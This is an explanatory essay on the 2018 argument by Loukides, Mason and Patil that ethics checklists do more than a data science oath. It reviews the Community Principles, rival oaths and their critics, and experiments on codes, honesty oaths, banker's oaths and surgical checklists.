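# DJ Patil's case for ethics checklists over a data science oath

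## The oaths and codes proposed for data scientists

In *Of Oaths and Checklists*, an essay published by the technology publisher O'Reilly in July 2018, Mike Loukides, Hilary Mason and DJ Patil argued that an ethical oath does little to change how people work with data. They held that a short checklist does more, provided a team works through it every time it releases software. Patil had been US Chief Data Scientist under President Obama. Mason, another data scientist, had already written a book with him, and Loukides was their editor, as Patil (2018) recounts in *Ethics + Data Science*. The essay is also the second chapter of Loukides, Mason and Patil's *Ethics and Data Science* (2018), a free 39-page book.

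Patil's name on the essay is a little surprising, because five months earlier he had opened a meeting in San Francisco where data scientists worked on a code of ethics for their profession. At about the same time, he had publicly called for such a code, citing the Hippocratic Oath as his example.

### Oaths, codes and checklists

An oath is a personal promise to keep to broad principles, usually made once and in public. An essay from the US Social Science Research Council ranks oaths and vows among the most serious promises. The Hippocratic Oath is the model for nearly everything proposed to data scientists, and it is still used in many wordings. *Use of the Hippocratic or other professional oaths in UK medical schools* (Ben Green, 2017) found that 19 of the 27 schools surveyed had their students take an oath of some kind. Engineers in Canada have had their own ceremony since the 1920s, with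 words by Rudyard Kipling, according to Teach Data Science, a blog for people who teach the subject.

A code of ethics is a written set of principles for a profession. Members may have to swear to it and may be penalized for breaking it. Computing had such codes long before 2018. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the engineering association IEEE and the American Statistical Association each have one that covers data, and *Doing Good Data Science* dates the ACM's to 1993. The Data Science Association, a non-profit in Denver, wrote rules of conduct when it was about two months old and had some 500 members, according to InformationWeek's *Data Scientists Create Code Of Professional Conduct*.

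An ethics checklist is a short list of questions that a team must answer at set points in a project. In O'Reilly's *Data's day of reckoning*, the team asks the questions at the start and at every later stage, and does not move on until each answer is yes. The idea comes from the surgeon Atul Gawande, whose book *The Checklist Manifesto* (2009) describes checklists in operating theatres. A University of Chicago programme applied it to data before Loukides, Mason and Patil did, posting an ethical checklist in September 2015. *Data Science for Undergraduates* (2018), a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, links to that checklist in a footnote.

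A run of public failures between 2016 and 2018 made these proposals urgent. Patil listed the US elections, Brexit, accidents with self-driving cars and "racist algorithms". One much-discussed algorithm estimated the risk that a defendant would commit another crime. Because Black defendants get rearrested at higher rates than white ones, the algorithm put a larger share of them in the medium and high risk groups. Bain's *Data Scientists, Take a Hippocratic Oath* relates that it took outside groups to draw attention to this. In 2018, news broke that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used the Facebook data of millions of people for political campaigns. Europe and California passed privacy laws, while the US Congress held hearings and, Patil complained, did nothing further. He welcomed regulation, but he focused on the people who build the products. He thought many of them had sound instincts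 that business pressure sidelined, while others did not know what to ask.

### The Community Principles

The largest attempt at a code began on 24 September 2017, when the financial data company Bloomberg announced the Community Principles on Ethical Data Sharing at the Data for Good Exchange, a conference it hosts in New York. Its partners in the project were BrightHive, a data company that works with social services, and Data for Democracy, which had started as an online community in December 2016. Bloomberg's interview with Lilian Huang, Data for Democracy's ethics lead, describes the group as a collective of more than 2,000 volunteers. Natalie Evans Harris of BrightHive, a former adviser to the US Chief Technology Officer, compared the project to the Hippocratic Oath and said that data scientists would need something similar as they became a profession, according to Bloomberg's *Data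 scientists to develop their own version of the 'Hippocratic Oath'* (2017).

The organisers wanted the text to come from the people who would live by it. According to Data for Democracy's *Code of Ethics* page, volunteers first put questions to the membership on Slack and Twitter and sorted the answers into five areas of concern: the data, the choice of problems, the models, the products made with them, and the community itself. Anyone could then submit a suggestion, and visitors to a website voted between pairs of suggestions. Focus groups were to meet online every two weeks through October and November. Bloomberg reported that more than 2,000 data scientists had taken part, but that was the size of the whole membership, so the number who answered was probably smaller. The target for the next round was 100,000.

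Smaller groups then wrote the principles, topic by topic. One group worked on provenance, the record of where data came from and what people have done to it. Data for Democracy's provenance draft for the *Code of Ethics* (2018) is dated two weeks before the San Francisco meeting. In *Bloomberg's It's Time for Data Ethics Conversations at Your Dinner Table*, Wright (2018) reported more than 100 volunteers from universities, nonprofits, government agencies and technology companies.

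Patil publicly called for a code in the same weeks, in a post titled *A Code of Ethics for Data Science*. He gave examples of data products that had done harm and pointed to the importance of the Hippocratic Oath in medicine. The data scientist Schaun Wheeler replied at length on Hacker Noon in *On the Difficulty of Creating a Data Science Code of Ethics*, where he doubted that any code could have prevented the cases Patil had in mind.

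On 6 February 2018 Patil opened the meeting at Bloomberg's San Francisco office. Eubanks (2018) noted in *A Hippocratic Oath for Data Science* that he called it the field's "Constitutional Convention". Lisa Green, who had helped to write the draft principles, described the meeting in *Community Principles on Ethical Data Sharing Presented at Bloomberg's Data for Good* (2018). Dozens of people in the room and hundreds more online commented in workshops and on Slack. The draft had 20 principles, and the organisers hoped for 100,000 signatures.

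Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist who studies how automated systems treat poor people, found the draft "ambitious, if vague". One line that she quoted would have had data scientists "remove data related to race, gender, disability, and religion, where possible" so as to reduce bias. That is a doubtful remedy. A team that has deleted the column for race can no longer easily check whether its model has disparate error rates, that is, whether it is wrong more often for one group than for another. The line did not survive into the final text. (A list of twenty one-line principles on the wiki that holds Data for Democracy's *Code of Ethics* (2018) is probably a different draft, since none of the lines Eubanks quoted is on it. Some of it is refreshingly blunt: "Bias will exist. Measure it. Plan for it.")

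Cheatography's *Community Principles on Ethical Data Practices Cheat Sheet* preserves the text as it stood in November 2018. Four values come first. Fairness means understanding, reducing and disclosing bias. Benefit means putting people before data. Openness covers humility as well as transparent practice, and reliability means knowing what is in the data, where it came from and how somebody made it. Ten principles follow, in summary:

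1. Consider getting informed consent from the people whom the data describe, and discard the data when the consent runs out.
2. Make a best effort to keep data, people and algorithms secure.
3. Make a best effort to stop anyone from re-identifying anonymous people, and support the right of those affected to an explanation, a remedy and a correction.
4. Be transparent by default where possible, with enough documentation for another trained person to judge the work.
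5. Include people from diverse backgrounds, and speak up when others shut them out.
6. Acknowledge and reduce unfair bias at every step, including in training and test data.
7. Treat a clear record of provenance as the norm.
8. Respect the tensions between the parties over privacy and ownership.
9. Communicate with care: disclose limitations, make clear who may feel the effects, and discuss whether to do the work at all.
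10. Use "ethical imagination" about what came before the work and what may come after it.

The principles are loosely worded. The first is to "consider (if not collect)" consent, the next two call only for a best effort, and transparency applies where possible. A data scientist could accept all ten in good faith and still release a product without asking anyone's permission.

By March 2018 the project had a second name. O'Reilly's (2018) conference page for Harris used "Data Sharing" in her biography and "Data Practices" in the description of her talks. The newer name suits the text better, since most of the principles concern how people collect, secure and describe data, not how they share it. It also made the project easy to confuse with the Manifesto for Data Practices, a separate document that came out of a different meeting but appeared alongside the Community Principles on datapractices.org.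 *10 Pragmatic Lessons for Building Data Collaboration* (McGarry, 2017) describes the manifesto as ready to sign and concerned with data work in general, and the principles as unfinished and concerned with ethics.

The manifesto moved to the Linux Foundation (2019), which looks after open-source projects, when the foundation took over DataPractices.org in March 2019 and announced free courses in data skills. LF AI & Data (2020), the foundation's branch for AI and data, then accepted DataPractices.org as an "incubation" project, the stage for young projects. The table in LF AI & Data's *Proposing Projects*, which the branch stopped maintaining in October 2024, still lists it at that stage. Both announcements cover the manifesto but omit the Community Principles.

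The Community Principles became the Global Data Ethics Pledge. By August 2018 Data for Democracy was inviting people to sign it and become "a data defender for life". Signers committed to fairness, openness, reliability, trust and social benefit. Four of these commitments are the values of the Community Principles put into the first person, often word for word. The fifth, trust, was new and meant using data in ways that maximise people's informed participation. The pledge left out the ten principles, which were more practical, so people signed the most general part of the code.

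Its organisers did not think signing was enough, though. The Global Data Ethics Pledge's *Working Groups 2018-2019* includes a planned group to collect toolkits, checklists and case studies, and another to press companies for structures such as an ethics compliance officer. Their view was close to that of Patil and his co-authors, who allowed in the essay that developing an oath has value even if the pledge itself has little. In September 2019 Bloomberg marked the second anniversary of the project, by then called the Global Data Ethics Project, with *Why We Need Community-Driven Tech Ethics*, which seems to be the last public sign of the project.

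### What other proposals would have people swear

Other writers proposed oaths of their own, which differ a good deal in whom they are meant to protect. The earliest is meant to protect people who rely on a model. Derman and Wilmott (2009) published it in *The Financial Modelers' Manifesto*, a few months after the financial crash of 2008, as five lines for people who build mathematical models for banks. The modeller would swear to remember that "I didn't make the world, and it doesn't satisfy my equations", to give users no false comfort about a model's accuracy, and to spell out its assumptions and oversights. Society is mentioned only in the last line, where the modeller admits that the work may have enormous effects on it, many of them beyond his or her understanding, but promises nothing about those effects.

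Wheeler's sketch is about duty to an employer or client. He adapted the ancient Hippocratic Oath to data science clause by clause. Data scientists would promise to leave whoever asked for help better off, to say openly when a task goes beyond their training, to take no personal advantage of what they find on the job, and to teach newcomers. Wheeler wrote this to show that, in his view, data science lacked a purpose as simple as the doctor's "save life" and a cohesive community to support a code. He did not want anyone to adopt his oath.

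The National Academies committee also adapted a physicians' oath, but a modern one from 1964, and it extended the duty to society at large. In the version that Teach Data Science prints beside the medical oath, data scientists would swear to avoid "misrepresentations of data and analysis results", respect the privacy of data subjects, and admit when they do not know something. They would also swear to remember that data "represent real people and situations" and that their work may add to inequality through algorithmic bias. The physicians' promise to prevent disease becomes a promise to "perform personalization where appropriate" while looking for a path to fair treatment, which Teach Data Science reasonably says misses the mark. The committee put its oath in an appendix, described it as "necessary but not sufficient", and hoped that it would start a discussion.

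Families Eubanks interviewed for her book *Automating Inequality* told her how digital tools had worsened bias and violated their rights, and she thought such people should have a voice in any code. She wrote her Oath of Digital Non-Harm on their behalf. Several of its nine promises are as broad as those in the other texts, such as the promise to build "bridges for human potential, not barriers". Others are specific enough that a breach could be identified. Those who take the oath promise not to keep data "just because I can", to always put informed consent ahead of convenient design, and to build no system that overturns a legal right of the poor. The promise on consent goes much further than the Community Principles do.

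Some calls for an oath came without a finished text. In January 2018, Smith and Shum (2018) introduced Microsoft's book on AI and society in *The Future Computed*. Brad Smith, the company's president, later spoke of "a Hippocratic Oath for coders" that would commit the designers of AI systems to do no harm, and he was pleased that students were writing versions of it, according to Microsoft's *Technology, ethics and the law*. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, also supported an oath, according to *Oaths and the ethics of automated data*, which criticizes the idea. In August 2019 the mathematician Hannah Fry of University College London called for a pledge for mathematicians, computer engineers and scientists in related fields. They would have to think hard about the possible applications of their work and pursue only those that at the least do society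 no harm, according to Sample (2019) in *Maths and tech specialists need Hippocratic oath, says academic*. Taken literally, the pledge would commit them to turning down some work, which few of the written oaths do.

Under Wheeler's oath, someone who breaks the promise may "rightfully lose the trust" of clients, and the National Academies' version ends with the respect that a faithful data scientist may enjoy. Cathy O'Neil, the author of *Weapons of Math Destruction*, wanted more than this. She set out a plan for an effective system in *To work for society, data scientists need a hippocratic oath with teeth*, an article published as the Cambridge Analytica scandal unfolded. Patil did not think medicine had solved the problem of enforcing an oath either. Asked in the video interview *Is there a data science code of ethics?* what he had learned from trying to set common rules for data, he said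 that action against a doctor who breaks the oath often comes too late. He added that the administrators and business people around the hospital may never have taken the oath and may be quite willing to sell the patients' data.

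## The essay's argument and its thirteen questions

Cathy O'Neil wanted an oath backed by penalties, but Loukides, Mason and Patil hardly mention penalties in the O'Reilly essay. They argue that an oath does little even for people who mean to keep it, and they make four objections to it.

### The charges against oaths

One criticism of oaths is that people take them once, if at all, and do not recite them every morning or periodically check whether they are living up to them. Another is that oaths consist of very broad principles. "First, do no harm" does not appear in the Hippocratic Oath, and for centuries it would have been of little use to patients anyway. Many died because their doctors, unaware that they were doing harm, did not believe in washing their hands.

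Patil and his coauthors also think that an oath can give cover to unethical work, since people who have endorsed one find it easy to believe that they cannot be doing wrong. Finally, they say that oaths do very little to connect principle to practice. A researcher who swears to obtain informed consent still has to work out how to get it from millions of people online, and how to teach them what the term means. This leads to the harshest remark in the essay, that an oath can become "dangerous", because people who do not know how to make a model fair may treat their oath as evidence that they are already doing so.

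Patil and his coauthors credit the previous year's debates with teaching developers that their work is not neutral, and so they see value in developing an oath. This is a limited concession, because if the good comes from the drafting, then the hundred or so volunteers who argued over the Community Principles got most of it, and the people who later signed the finished pledge got very little.

Loukides (2015) was more favorable to oaths in *Programming, oaths, and users*. He thought their purpose was to state what supposedly "goes without saying", because otherwise nobody says it, and he faulted a proposed oath for programmers for leaving out the user. Three years later, he helped make a similar case for checklists.

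### The checklist

The essay's argument for checklists comes from surgery. Everyone in a hospital knows that a surgeon should scrub before operating, should not amputate the wrong leg and should not leave a sponge inside the patient, but surgeons and nurses still make these mistakes under stress. According to the essay, Atul Gawande found that simple checklists could eliminate them "almost completely", and the doctors who found the lists insultingly simple were the ones who kept making mistakes. Staff go through the list at every operation, and they are unlikely to forget to scrub if they have to tick a box afterwards.

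The essay's checklist has thirteen questions for data projects. A team goes over them when it starts on a product, so that the requirements do not surprise the developers at the last minute. It works through them again at every release and ticks every box before the public gets the software. The table paraphrases the questions in their original order and pairs each with the nearest of the ten Community Principles.

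| Subject | What the team asks | Nearest Community Principle |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 1. Have we listed the ways people could attack or abuse this technology? | Ethical imagination (10) |
| Training data | 2. Have we tested that the training data are fair and representative? 3. Do we understand where bias in the data could come from? | Bias (6) |
| The team | 4. Do we have a range of opinions, backgrounds and ways of thinking? | Diversity (5) |
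| Consent | 5. What kind of consent do we need from users? 6. Do we have a way to collect it? 7. Have we made clear to users what they are agreeing to? | Consent (1) |
| When things go wrong | 8. Is there redress for people whom the results harm? 9. Can we shut the software down if it behaves badly? | Remedy and correction (3) for question 8; none for question 9 |
| Fair results | 10. Have we tested for fairness to different groups of users? 11. Have we tested for disparate error rates? 12. Do we watch for model drift, so that the software stays fair? | Bias (6) for questions 10 and 11; none for question 12 |
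| Security | 13. Do we have a plan to protect users' data? | Security (2) |

Question 12 covers model drift, the change in a model's performance as the world comes to differ from the model's training data. The checklist goes further than the Community Principles on two subjects, model drift and the means to shut software down. Both concern what happens after release, which people who write principles seem to think about less than people who run software do.

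The authors say that the list covers most of what they have seen in data oaths. However, four of the ten principles in the Cheatography text have no matching question. Teams do not have to ask where the data came from, document their work so that another trained person could judge it, or consider who owns the data. The principle on careful communication, which also has no matching question, includes whether to do the work at all, so a team could tick all thirteen boxes for a product that it should never have built.

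The questions on consent have a smaller gap: all three are about users, and the people with most at stake are often not users. For example, it is the court that uses the software estimating a defendant's risk of reoffending. Eubanks had objected in February that the people whom automated systems target had no voice in the draft principles, and the list does not give them one either. It has a question about the make-up of the team but none about consulting anyone outside it.

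The authors invite teams to fill these gaps themselves. Patil described the book as a "0.1 release" and asked readers to report what worked. Speaking later in *Is there a data science code of ethics?*, he added questions beyond the thirteen, such as who will maintain the model and what happens if the team has to remove some of the data.

### The government's 46 questions

The British government had just published a longer alternative, a Data Ethics Framework for the public sector. It has seven principles and a workbook in which teams record their ethical decisions, as UKAuthority reported at its launch. Loukides, Mason and Patil accepted that anyone who finished the workbook would have thought carefully about ethics, but they rejected it because it has 46 open-ended questions. Asking developers for that many substantive answers, they wrote, is an effective way to make sure that "ethical thought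 doesn't happen". They preferred questions like "have we done this?", which are harder to evade. A team either has a mechanism for gathering consent or it doesn't, and if it ticks the box, it has at least gone on record as having one.

The comparison is a little unfair to the workbook. According to a copy of the official guidance in *Data Ethics Framework* (2019), developers were supposed to complete it with data governance specialists and people who knew the service before the project began, and the team then decided how often to come back to it. That is a good deal of work, but a team would do it far less often than it releases software. The essay also offers no evidence that people faced with 46 questions stop thinking, though this is a plausible guess by three people who know developers well.

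Open questions also let readers judge the quality of a written answer, an advantage the essay does not mention. A tick looks the same whether the work behind it was thorough or careless.

The government has since moved somewhat towards easier forms. *Data Ethics Framework* (2020) has a scoring scale that helps teams see which parts of a project need more work. According to *Building trust in data and AI* (2025), officials heard from more than 100 users before renaming it the Data and AI Ethics Framework and adding a self-assessment tool in December 2025. They were also considering an interactive online version that would be easier to use.

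### What the companion article adds

The same thirteen questions appear in O'Reilly's *Data's day of reckoning*, where the three authors say much more about the organisation around the list. The rule there, that every answer must be yes before the next stage, is stricter than the essay's. (Taken literally it is impossible, because "What kind of user consent do we need?" has no yes or no answer.)

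Patil and his coauthors write that "individual responsibility isn't sufficient". One person who objects is easy to overrule, so they want any member of a data team to be able to stop a release. Their model is the andon cord at Toyota, which any worker could pull to halt the production line until managers and operators had dealt with the problem. A product or feature would likewise stay offline until the team had resolved the problem.

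Patil and his coauthors want people who still feel that nobody has listened to be able to take a concern higher without fear of retaliation. They point to the US State Department, where any diplomat can use a dissent channel to reach the Secretary of State, and to American health plans, where a compliance officer reports directly to the board. They also suggest that companies could work with an outside body, such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, to investigate whistleblowers' reports.

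The essay also proposes that interviewers ask candidates what they would do if they were not supposed to use race in a model but found another variable that stood in for it. The question has no correct answer and is meant to show how the candidate thinks. Colleges would teach ethics and security in every technical course, not only in electives. Patil and his coauthors are more hesitant about the law. They say that "we may need to consider regulation", but complain that policy nearly always lags behind technology. They also reject review boards like those that approve medical experiments, which they consider too complex and slow for data work.

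### Turning the charges on the checklist

The clearest advantage of a checklist is that people use it repeatedly, whereas they take an oath only once. But a team that releases software three times a week would go through the list more than 150 times a year, and the hundredth reading is unlikely to be as careful as the first.

Some of the questions are too general. A team can find out whether it is able to shut its software down by trying, but it can't find out that way whether its data are "fair", a word that appears in some form in three of the thirteen questions. Loukides and colleagues admit in the first chapter of their book that defining fairness is "difficult, and perhaps impossible". They reasonably reply that nobody has to solve the problem in advance, but this leaves each team to decide what it is confirming when it ticks those questions.

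The list connects principle to practice better than an oath does because it names tasks, but it does not explain how to carry them out. The essay's own example against oaths was the difficulty of getting informed consent at internet scale, and a team does not learn how to get it by reading "Do we have a mechanism for gathering consent from users?"

The comparison with surgery is weakest here. Gawande's surgeons knew what to do and sometimes forgot, so a reminder was enough. The essay describes data scientists who often do not know how to be fair. They are more like the doctors who never washed their hands and would not have thought to put handwashing on a checklist.

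A completed checklist may give more cover than an oath does. Suppose, for example, that a payments company has a model that flags possible fraudsters, and the team tests it on 10,000 honest customers. The model wrongly flags 400 of the 8,000 customers in group A (5%) and 300 of the 2,000 in group B (15%). An honest customer in group B is three times as likely to be flagged, and the group accounts for 43% of the false alarms but only a fifth of the honest customers.

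The team can now truthfully tick the box for testing for disparate error rates and release the model the same afternoon. The question covers only whether the team ran a test and sets no limit on the disparity the test may show. The stricter rule in the companion article would not prevent the release either, because the team's answer is yes. Patil and his coauthors concede that teams can take shortcuts and that an analysis might be inadequate. In this case the analysis was adequate, but the team ignored the result. If a customer complained, the company could produce a signed record of its fairness testing.

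It would help if the company allowed no group's false-alarm rate to be more than one and a half times another's. Group B's rate could then be at most 7.5%, or 150 false alarms, half the present number. But somebody would have to choose that limit and defend it, and if the team met it simply by flagging fewer people in group B, more real fraud in that group would get through. Without a limit, the best safeguard the essay proposes is the andon cord, since an engineer who thought 15% unacceptable could stop the release. That safeguard depends on how much power the company gives its engineers, whatever is on the checklist.

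### Other people's objections to oaths and codes

Schaun Wheeler, the data scientist who had adapted the Hippocratic Oath clause by clause, did not think a code could work. He wrote on HackerNoon that codes are "just words" unless someone can punish the people who disregard them, which no community of data scientists could do. The essay does not share this objection, which also applies to a voluntary checklist. But an employer can enforce a checklist more easily than an oath, by refusing to release anything without a completed checklist.

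Four days later Wheeler put the point as a dilemma, which Global Nerdy's *Data science reading list for Wednesday, October 31, 2018* (2018) reprints. A code is unnecessary if everyone will adopt it because it feels right, and if they won't, it is a means of coercing those who disagree. The dilemma leaves out people who agree with a principle but forget it when a deadline is close, and these are the people Loukides, Mason and Patil had most in mind. A reminder might well be enough for them, without persuasion or punishment.

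Wheeler's other main objection was that the failures were failures of competence. In HackerNoon's *Can we be honest about ethics*, he listed the COMPAS algorithm for predicting reoffending, Amazon's same-day delivery, which had left out poorer and less white areas, and a tool for detecting child abuse that confused poverty with neglect. He believed that none of the designers intended the result and that all of them would have changed their product if they had known. Patil and his co-authors largely agree, since they too think that most people want to be fair. A checklist does better than an oath in such cases because someone who has to compare error rates between groups may find a bias that nobody suspected, although only if somebody has thought to put that comparison on the list.

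Wheeler added that signing requires no sacrifice, so ethical and unethical practitioners look the same once they have signed. He wanted a code that requires sacrifices of its members, such as teaching newcomers in their own time or telling a client openly that they have never built this kind of model before. Ticking a checklist item requires about as little sacrifice as signing, unless somebody inspects the work behind it.

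The case of Rishiraj Pravahan, a data scientist at AT&T, suggests that competence is not the whole problem. According to WIRED's *Should Data Scientists Adhere to a Hippocratic Oath?*, he and a colleague declined to work on what they considered an unethical project with another company. AT&T respected their wishes but assigned other people and went ahead. Pravahan still supported the pledge, and his position has some merit, because AT&T would have struggled to find replacements if nearly every data scientist had taken it. Short of that, an oath lets one person stay out of the project but does not stop it. A checklist would not stop it either, because the replacements can fill it in. The andon cord does address this case, since it halts the product and not just one employee's part in it.

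The privacy activist Aral Balkan feared that a code could make matters worse. He told WIRED that corporations would use it to signal virtue while carrying on as before, and he preferred the EU's new data protection law. The essay makes the same charge about cover, but Balkan aimed it at companies more than at individuals. The three authors say in the companion article that organisations often point to their principles to draw attention away from unethical projects. They don't consider that a company could do the same with a checklist, though the fraud example shows how easily it could.

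Kate Mannell, Robbie Fordyce and Suneel Jethani made the most general case against an oath in *Oaths and the ethics of automated data*, published online in 2022. They argue that an oath is an individual remedy for a systemic problem. Medicine has a clear profession that can discipline its members, but so many kinds of people handle data that it is unclear who would take the oath or how anyone would sanction them. Harms from data are also harder to define than harms to a patient. An oath would therefore do little for users and would mostly penalise workers, while the companies that profit from the data would escape responsibility. Jethani (2022), in *AI and data ethics*, noted that it is not clear what consequences anyone would face for a breach.

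The companion article's remark about individual responsibility is part of this argument. A checklist is also less individual than an oath, because a whole team answers it. But the team still works for the company, and none of the thirteen questions is about how the company makes money. If something goes wrong, management can blame whoever ticked the box.

Mannell, Fordyce and Jethani acknowledge that proposals for oaths can catalyze cultural change in the technology industry, which is close to the essay's concession about drafting. Others still think this is reason enough to have an oath. In *An Oath for the Data Professional* (2025), van Dijk, van Steenbergen and Ravesteijn developed a new oath from a literature review and a focus group. They based it on eight values, including dignity, justice and self-control, and acknowledged its cultural and regulatory limits.

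### Patil's later statements

In *On Data Ethics*, an interview with Jeff Kampfe from April 2019, after the essay, Patil called codes and oaths "necessary, but not sufficient" and said they were not very effective at policing an organisation. Calling them necessary goes further than the essay, in which he and his co-authors doubted that oaths had much value. He did not mention the thirteen questions, but he took a simpler idea from the book, that any technology team should be able to ask "How could this go wrong?"

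He also told Kampfe that the first mistake technologists make is to leave the people their work will affect out of the discussion. He said teams imagine cheerful, typical users and never a victim of domestic violence or a drug addict. Eubanks's objection is much the same, and the checklist has no question that addresses it.

Noyes (2019), in *Code of Ethics Can Guide Responsible Data Use*, reported that by September 2019 Patil was again calling for a set of principles akin to the Hippocratic Oath. The simplest explanation consistent with the essay is that he wanted both a code to state what the profession believes and a checklist to apply those beliefs in its work.

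His more recent remarks are mostly about institutions. At a Georgetown University event one November, in 2024 or later, he said that legislation had been largely ineffective against the misuse of data. He urged students to join companies and change them from within, and called for whistleblower protection, according to The Hoya's *AI, Data Expert Praises DEI, Warns Against Data Misuse*. But in *DJ Patil*, a September 2025 episode of the podcast The Road to Accountable AI, he said that AI needs public policy as a steering wheel, not just more speed. He had hoped for something similar at the San Francisco meeting in 2018, when he told WIRED that he would like the data scientists' code to start to define policy.

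## Trials of oaths, codes and checklists

Loukides, Mason and Patil did not run a trial to show that checklists work better than oaths. Other researchers have run experiments on codes, oaths and checklists, though mostly outside data science.

### Showing developers a code

Four months after the essay, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) published an experiment, *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers what they would do in 11 short scenarios, most of which came from questions that programmers had posted online. Participants had to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The rest read that it rested on the ACM code, and they saw a short version with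 a link to the full text. For each scenario, participants picked one of two actions or said they were unsure.

The code made no significant difference in any scenario for students or professionals. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software kept a car's emissions within the limits only when it detected an inspection. Of the 49 professionals who saw the code, 21 were willing to write software that evades a test, as were 21 of the 56 who did not see it.

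This supports the essay's doubts about broad principles, but only weakly. Both groups had read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a code with a vaguer appeal. Nobody took an oath, and the study recorded intentions rather than behaviour. McNamara and colleagues also had only about 50 professionals in each group. Researchers need about 400 per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which is about what the best honesty oaths achieve.

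In a more encouraging side result, none of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story would have written the software, while 12 of the other 44 would have. Perhaps remembering a scandal influences students' decisions more than a principle does, but students who follow the news may also differ in other ways.

### Promising to be honest

The largest experiment on oaths, reported by Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025) in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, had 21,506 participants in Britain and the United States. In an online tax game, they earned a little money by sorting numbers, then reported their income and paid 35% of the reported amount in tax, which went to the Red Cross. Someone who earned £1 could keep all of it, instead of 65p, by reporting no income. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of 21 oaths or to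 no oath, with roughly a thousand in each group.

People who took no oath declared 82.3% of their income on average, and people who took one declared 86.2%. That is a small effect, 0.09 standard deviations, and only ten of the 21 wordings made a significant difference. *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (2024), a preprint of the same study, has the results for every wording, including these:

| What participants promised | Average share of income declared | Participants who under-reported |
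|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| To give honest information in the study | 85.0% | 27.5% |
| The same, to earn fellow citizens' trust | 82.7% | 28.8% |
| The same, sworn on their honour | 84.5% | 28.1% |
| The same, as "an honest person" | 84.7% | 27.8% |
| The same, understanding that misreporting is forbidden | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| To be honest when reporting their income from the sorting task | 89.7% | 18.5% |

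Promises that invoked honour, trust or good character, which sound most like a professional oath, had no credible effect, whereas the promise that named the act of reporting income cut the tax lost from 21.9% to 11.6%. In the Max Planck Society's *Oath against tax evasion*, Isabel Thielmann, one of the researchers, contrasted this specific wording with a general promise to accept "the principles of ethical conduct". Most of the oaths proposed to data scientists are closer to the general promise. The contrast is somewhat less firm than it looks in the table, because no wording did reliably better than the plain promise of honest information after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

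The most effective oath is almost a checklist item, since it names one act and the person reads it shortly before doing it. To that extent the experiment supports the essay, even though it tested oaths. It gives less support to ticking boxes. Half of the oath-takers ticked a box and half typed the oath out. This made little difference overall, but with the most effective oath, those who ticked a box declared 86.9% of their income and those who typed it out declared 92.4%.

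*Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2023), an earlier series of seven experiments with 7,566 people, also found a small benefit from oaths. The oath worked less well when participants also felt committed to another person, such as a partner who would share the proceeds of a lie. Data scientists are often in that position, because their colleagues want a release to go ahead.

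The tax game has a more basic limitation as evidence about data ethics. The participants had just seen how much they had earned and only had to resist keeping too much of it, but a promise of honesty can't help a data scientist who doesn't know that a model is biased.

### An oath taken once in a career

In the tax game, participants who took the oath before the sorting task declared 85.0% of their income, and those who took it just before reporting declared 87.4%. Zickfeld and colleagues considered this difference too small to matter. But the sorting took two minutes at most, so even the earlier oath came only minutes before reporting, while a physician's oath is supposed to last for decades. They left open how long the effect of an oath lasts.

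Some evidence about older oaths comes from Dutch banks, where the law has since 2015 required every employee to swear, among other things, to make the customer's interests central. For *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, Weitzel and Kirchler (2022) sent trained auditors to 201 branches to pose as customers who had €12,000 in savings and wanted an €8,000 car loan. A Dutch budgeting institute would have advised such a customer to keep about €3,800 in reserve, leaving enough to buy the car without borrowing. Even so, 46.3% of advisers favoured the loan.

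Some auditors, assigned at random, began by mentioning the banker's oath and asking what it was for. In those conversations, 29.9% of advisers favoured the loan. Other auditors asked how the bank protected its customers' interests, without mentioning the oath, and this had no such effect. The oath seems to have mattered to advisers, though many seem to have needed a reminder of it. They may also have feared a complaint from a customer who knew about the oath. Because every Dutch banker has to swear it, Weitzel and Kirchler could measure the effect of a reminder but not of the oath itself.

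This is good evidence for the essay's claim that people do not revisit their oaths. It also suggests a remedy that Loukides, Mason and Patil did not consider: keeping the oath and reminding people of it at the moment of decision. Many bankers could use such a reminder, since two thirds of the Dutch finance staff who had sworn the oath did not feel bound by it, according to research reported in DutchNews' *Bankers must uphold oath of integrity, says finance minister* (2016).

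Evidence from Dutch accountants is more favourable to oaths. Heese, Pérez Cavazos and Peter (2023), in *When Executives Pledge Integrity*, studied a 2016 regulation that introduced an integrity pledge for the profession. Companies whose chief financial officer had sworn did less to make their reported profits look better, whether through accounting adjustments or business decisions, according to the UC San Diego Rady School of Management's *Financial Integrity Oaths Reduce Corporate Corruption* (2023). This was not a randomised trial, and companies with such officers may differ from others, but the result counts against the view that an oath taken once is useless.

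An oath's effect also seems to depend on who knows about it. *Why do oaths work?* (Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval, 2023) reports a laboratory game with 607 participants, in which financial advisers described an investment to investors who could not see its quality. About 10% of advisers were always truthful without an oath, compared with about 40% when they swore one that the investors did not know about and about 75% when the investors knew. People affected by a model rarely know who built it, let alone what that person has sworn, so a data scientist's oath would usually be closer to the one the investors did not know about.

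### Checklists in operating theatres

The essay relies on Gawande's account of surgery, where checklists could supposedly eliminate simple mistakes "almost completely". The best-known numbers come from *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009), which Gawande co-wrote. The researchers introduced a 19-item checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, and compared 3,733 patients treated before the change with 3,955 treated after it. Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and major complications from 11.0% to 7.0%.

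These are large improvements, but nearly two thirds of the complications remained. That figure may be an unfair test of the essay's claim, since many complications have nothing to do with forgotten sponges. A better test is how often staff completed six basic safety steps that the researchers tracked, such as counting the sponges and confirming the patient's identity. Staff completed all six for 34.2% of patients before the checklist and 56.7% afterwards, which is still far short of the essay's "almost completely".

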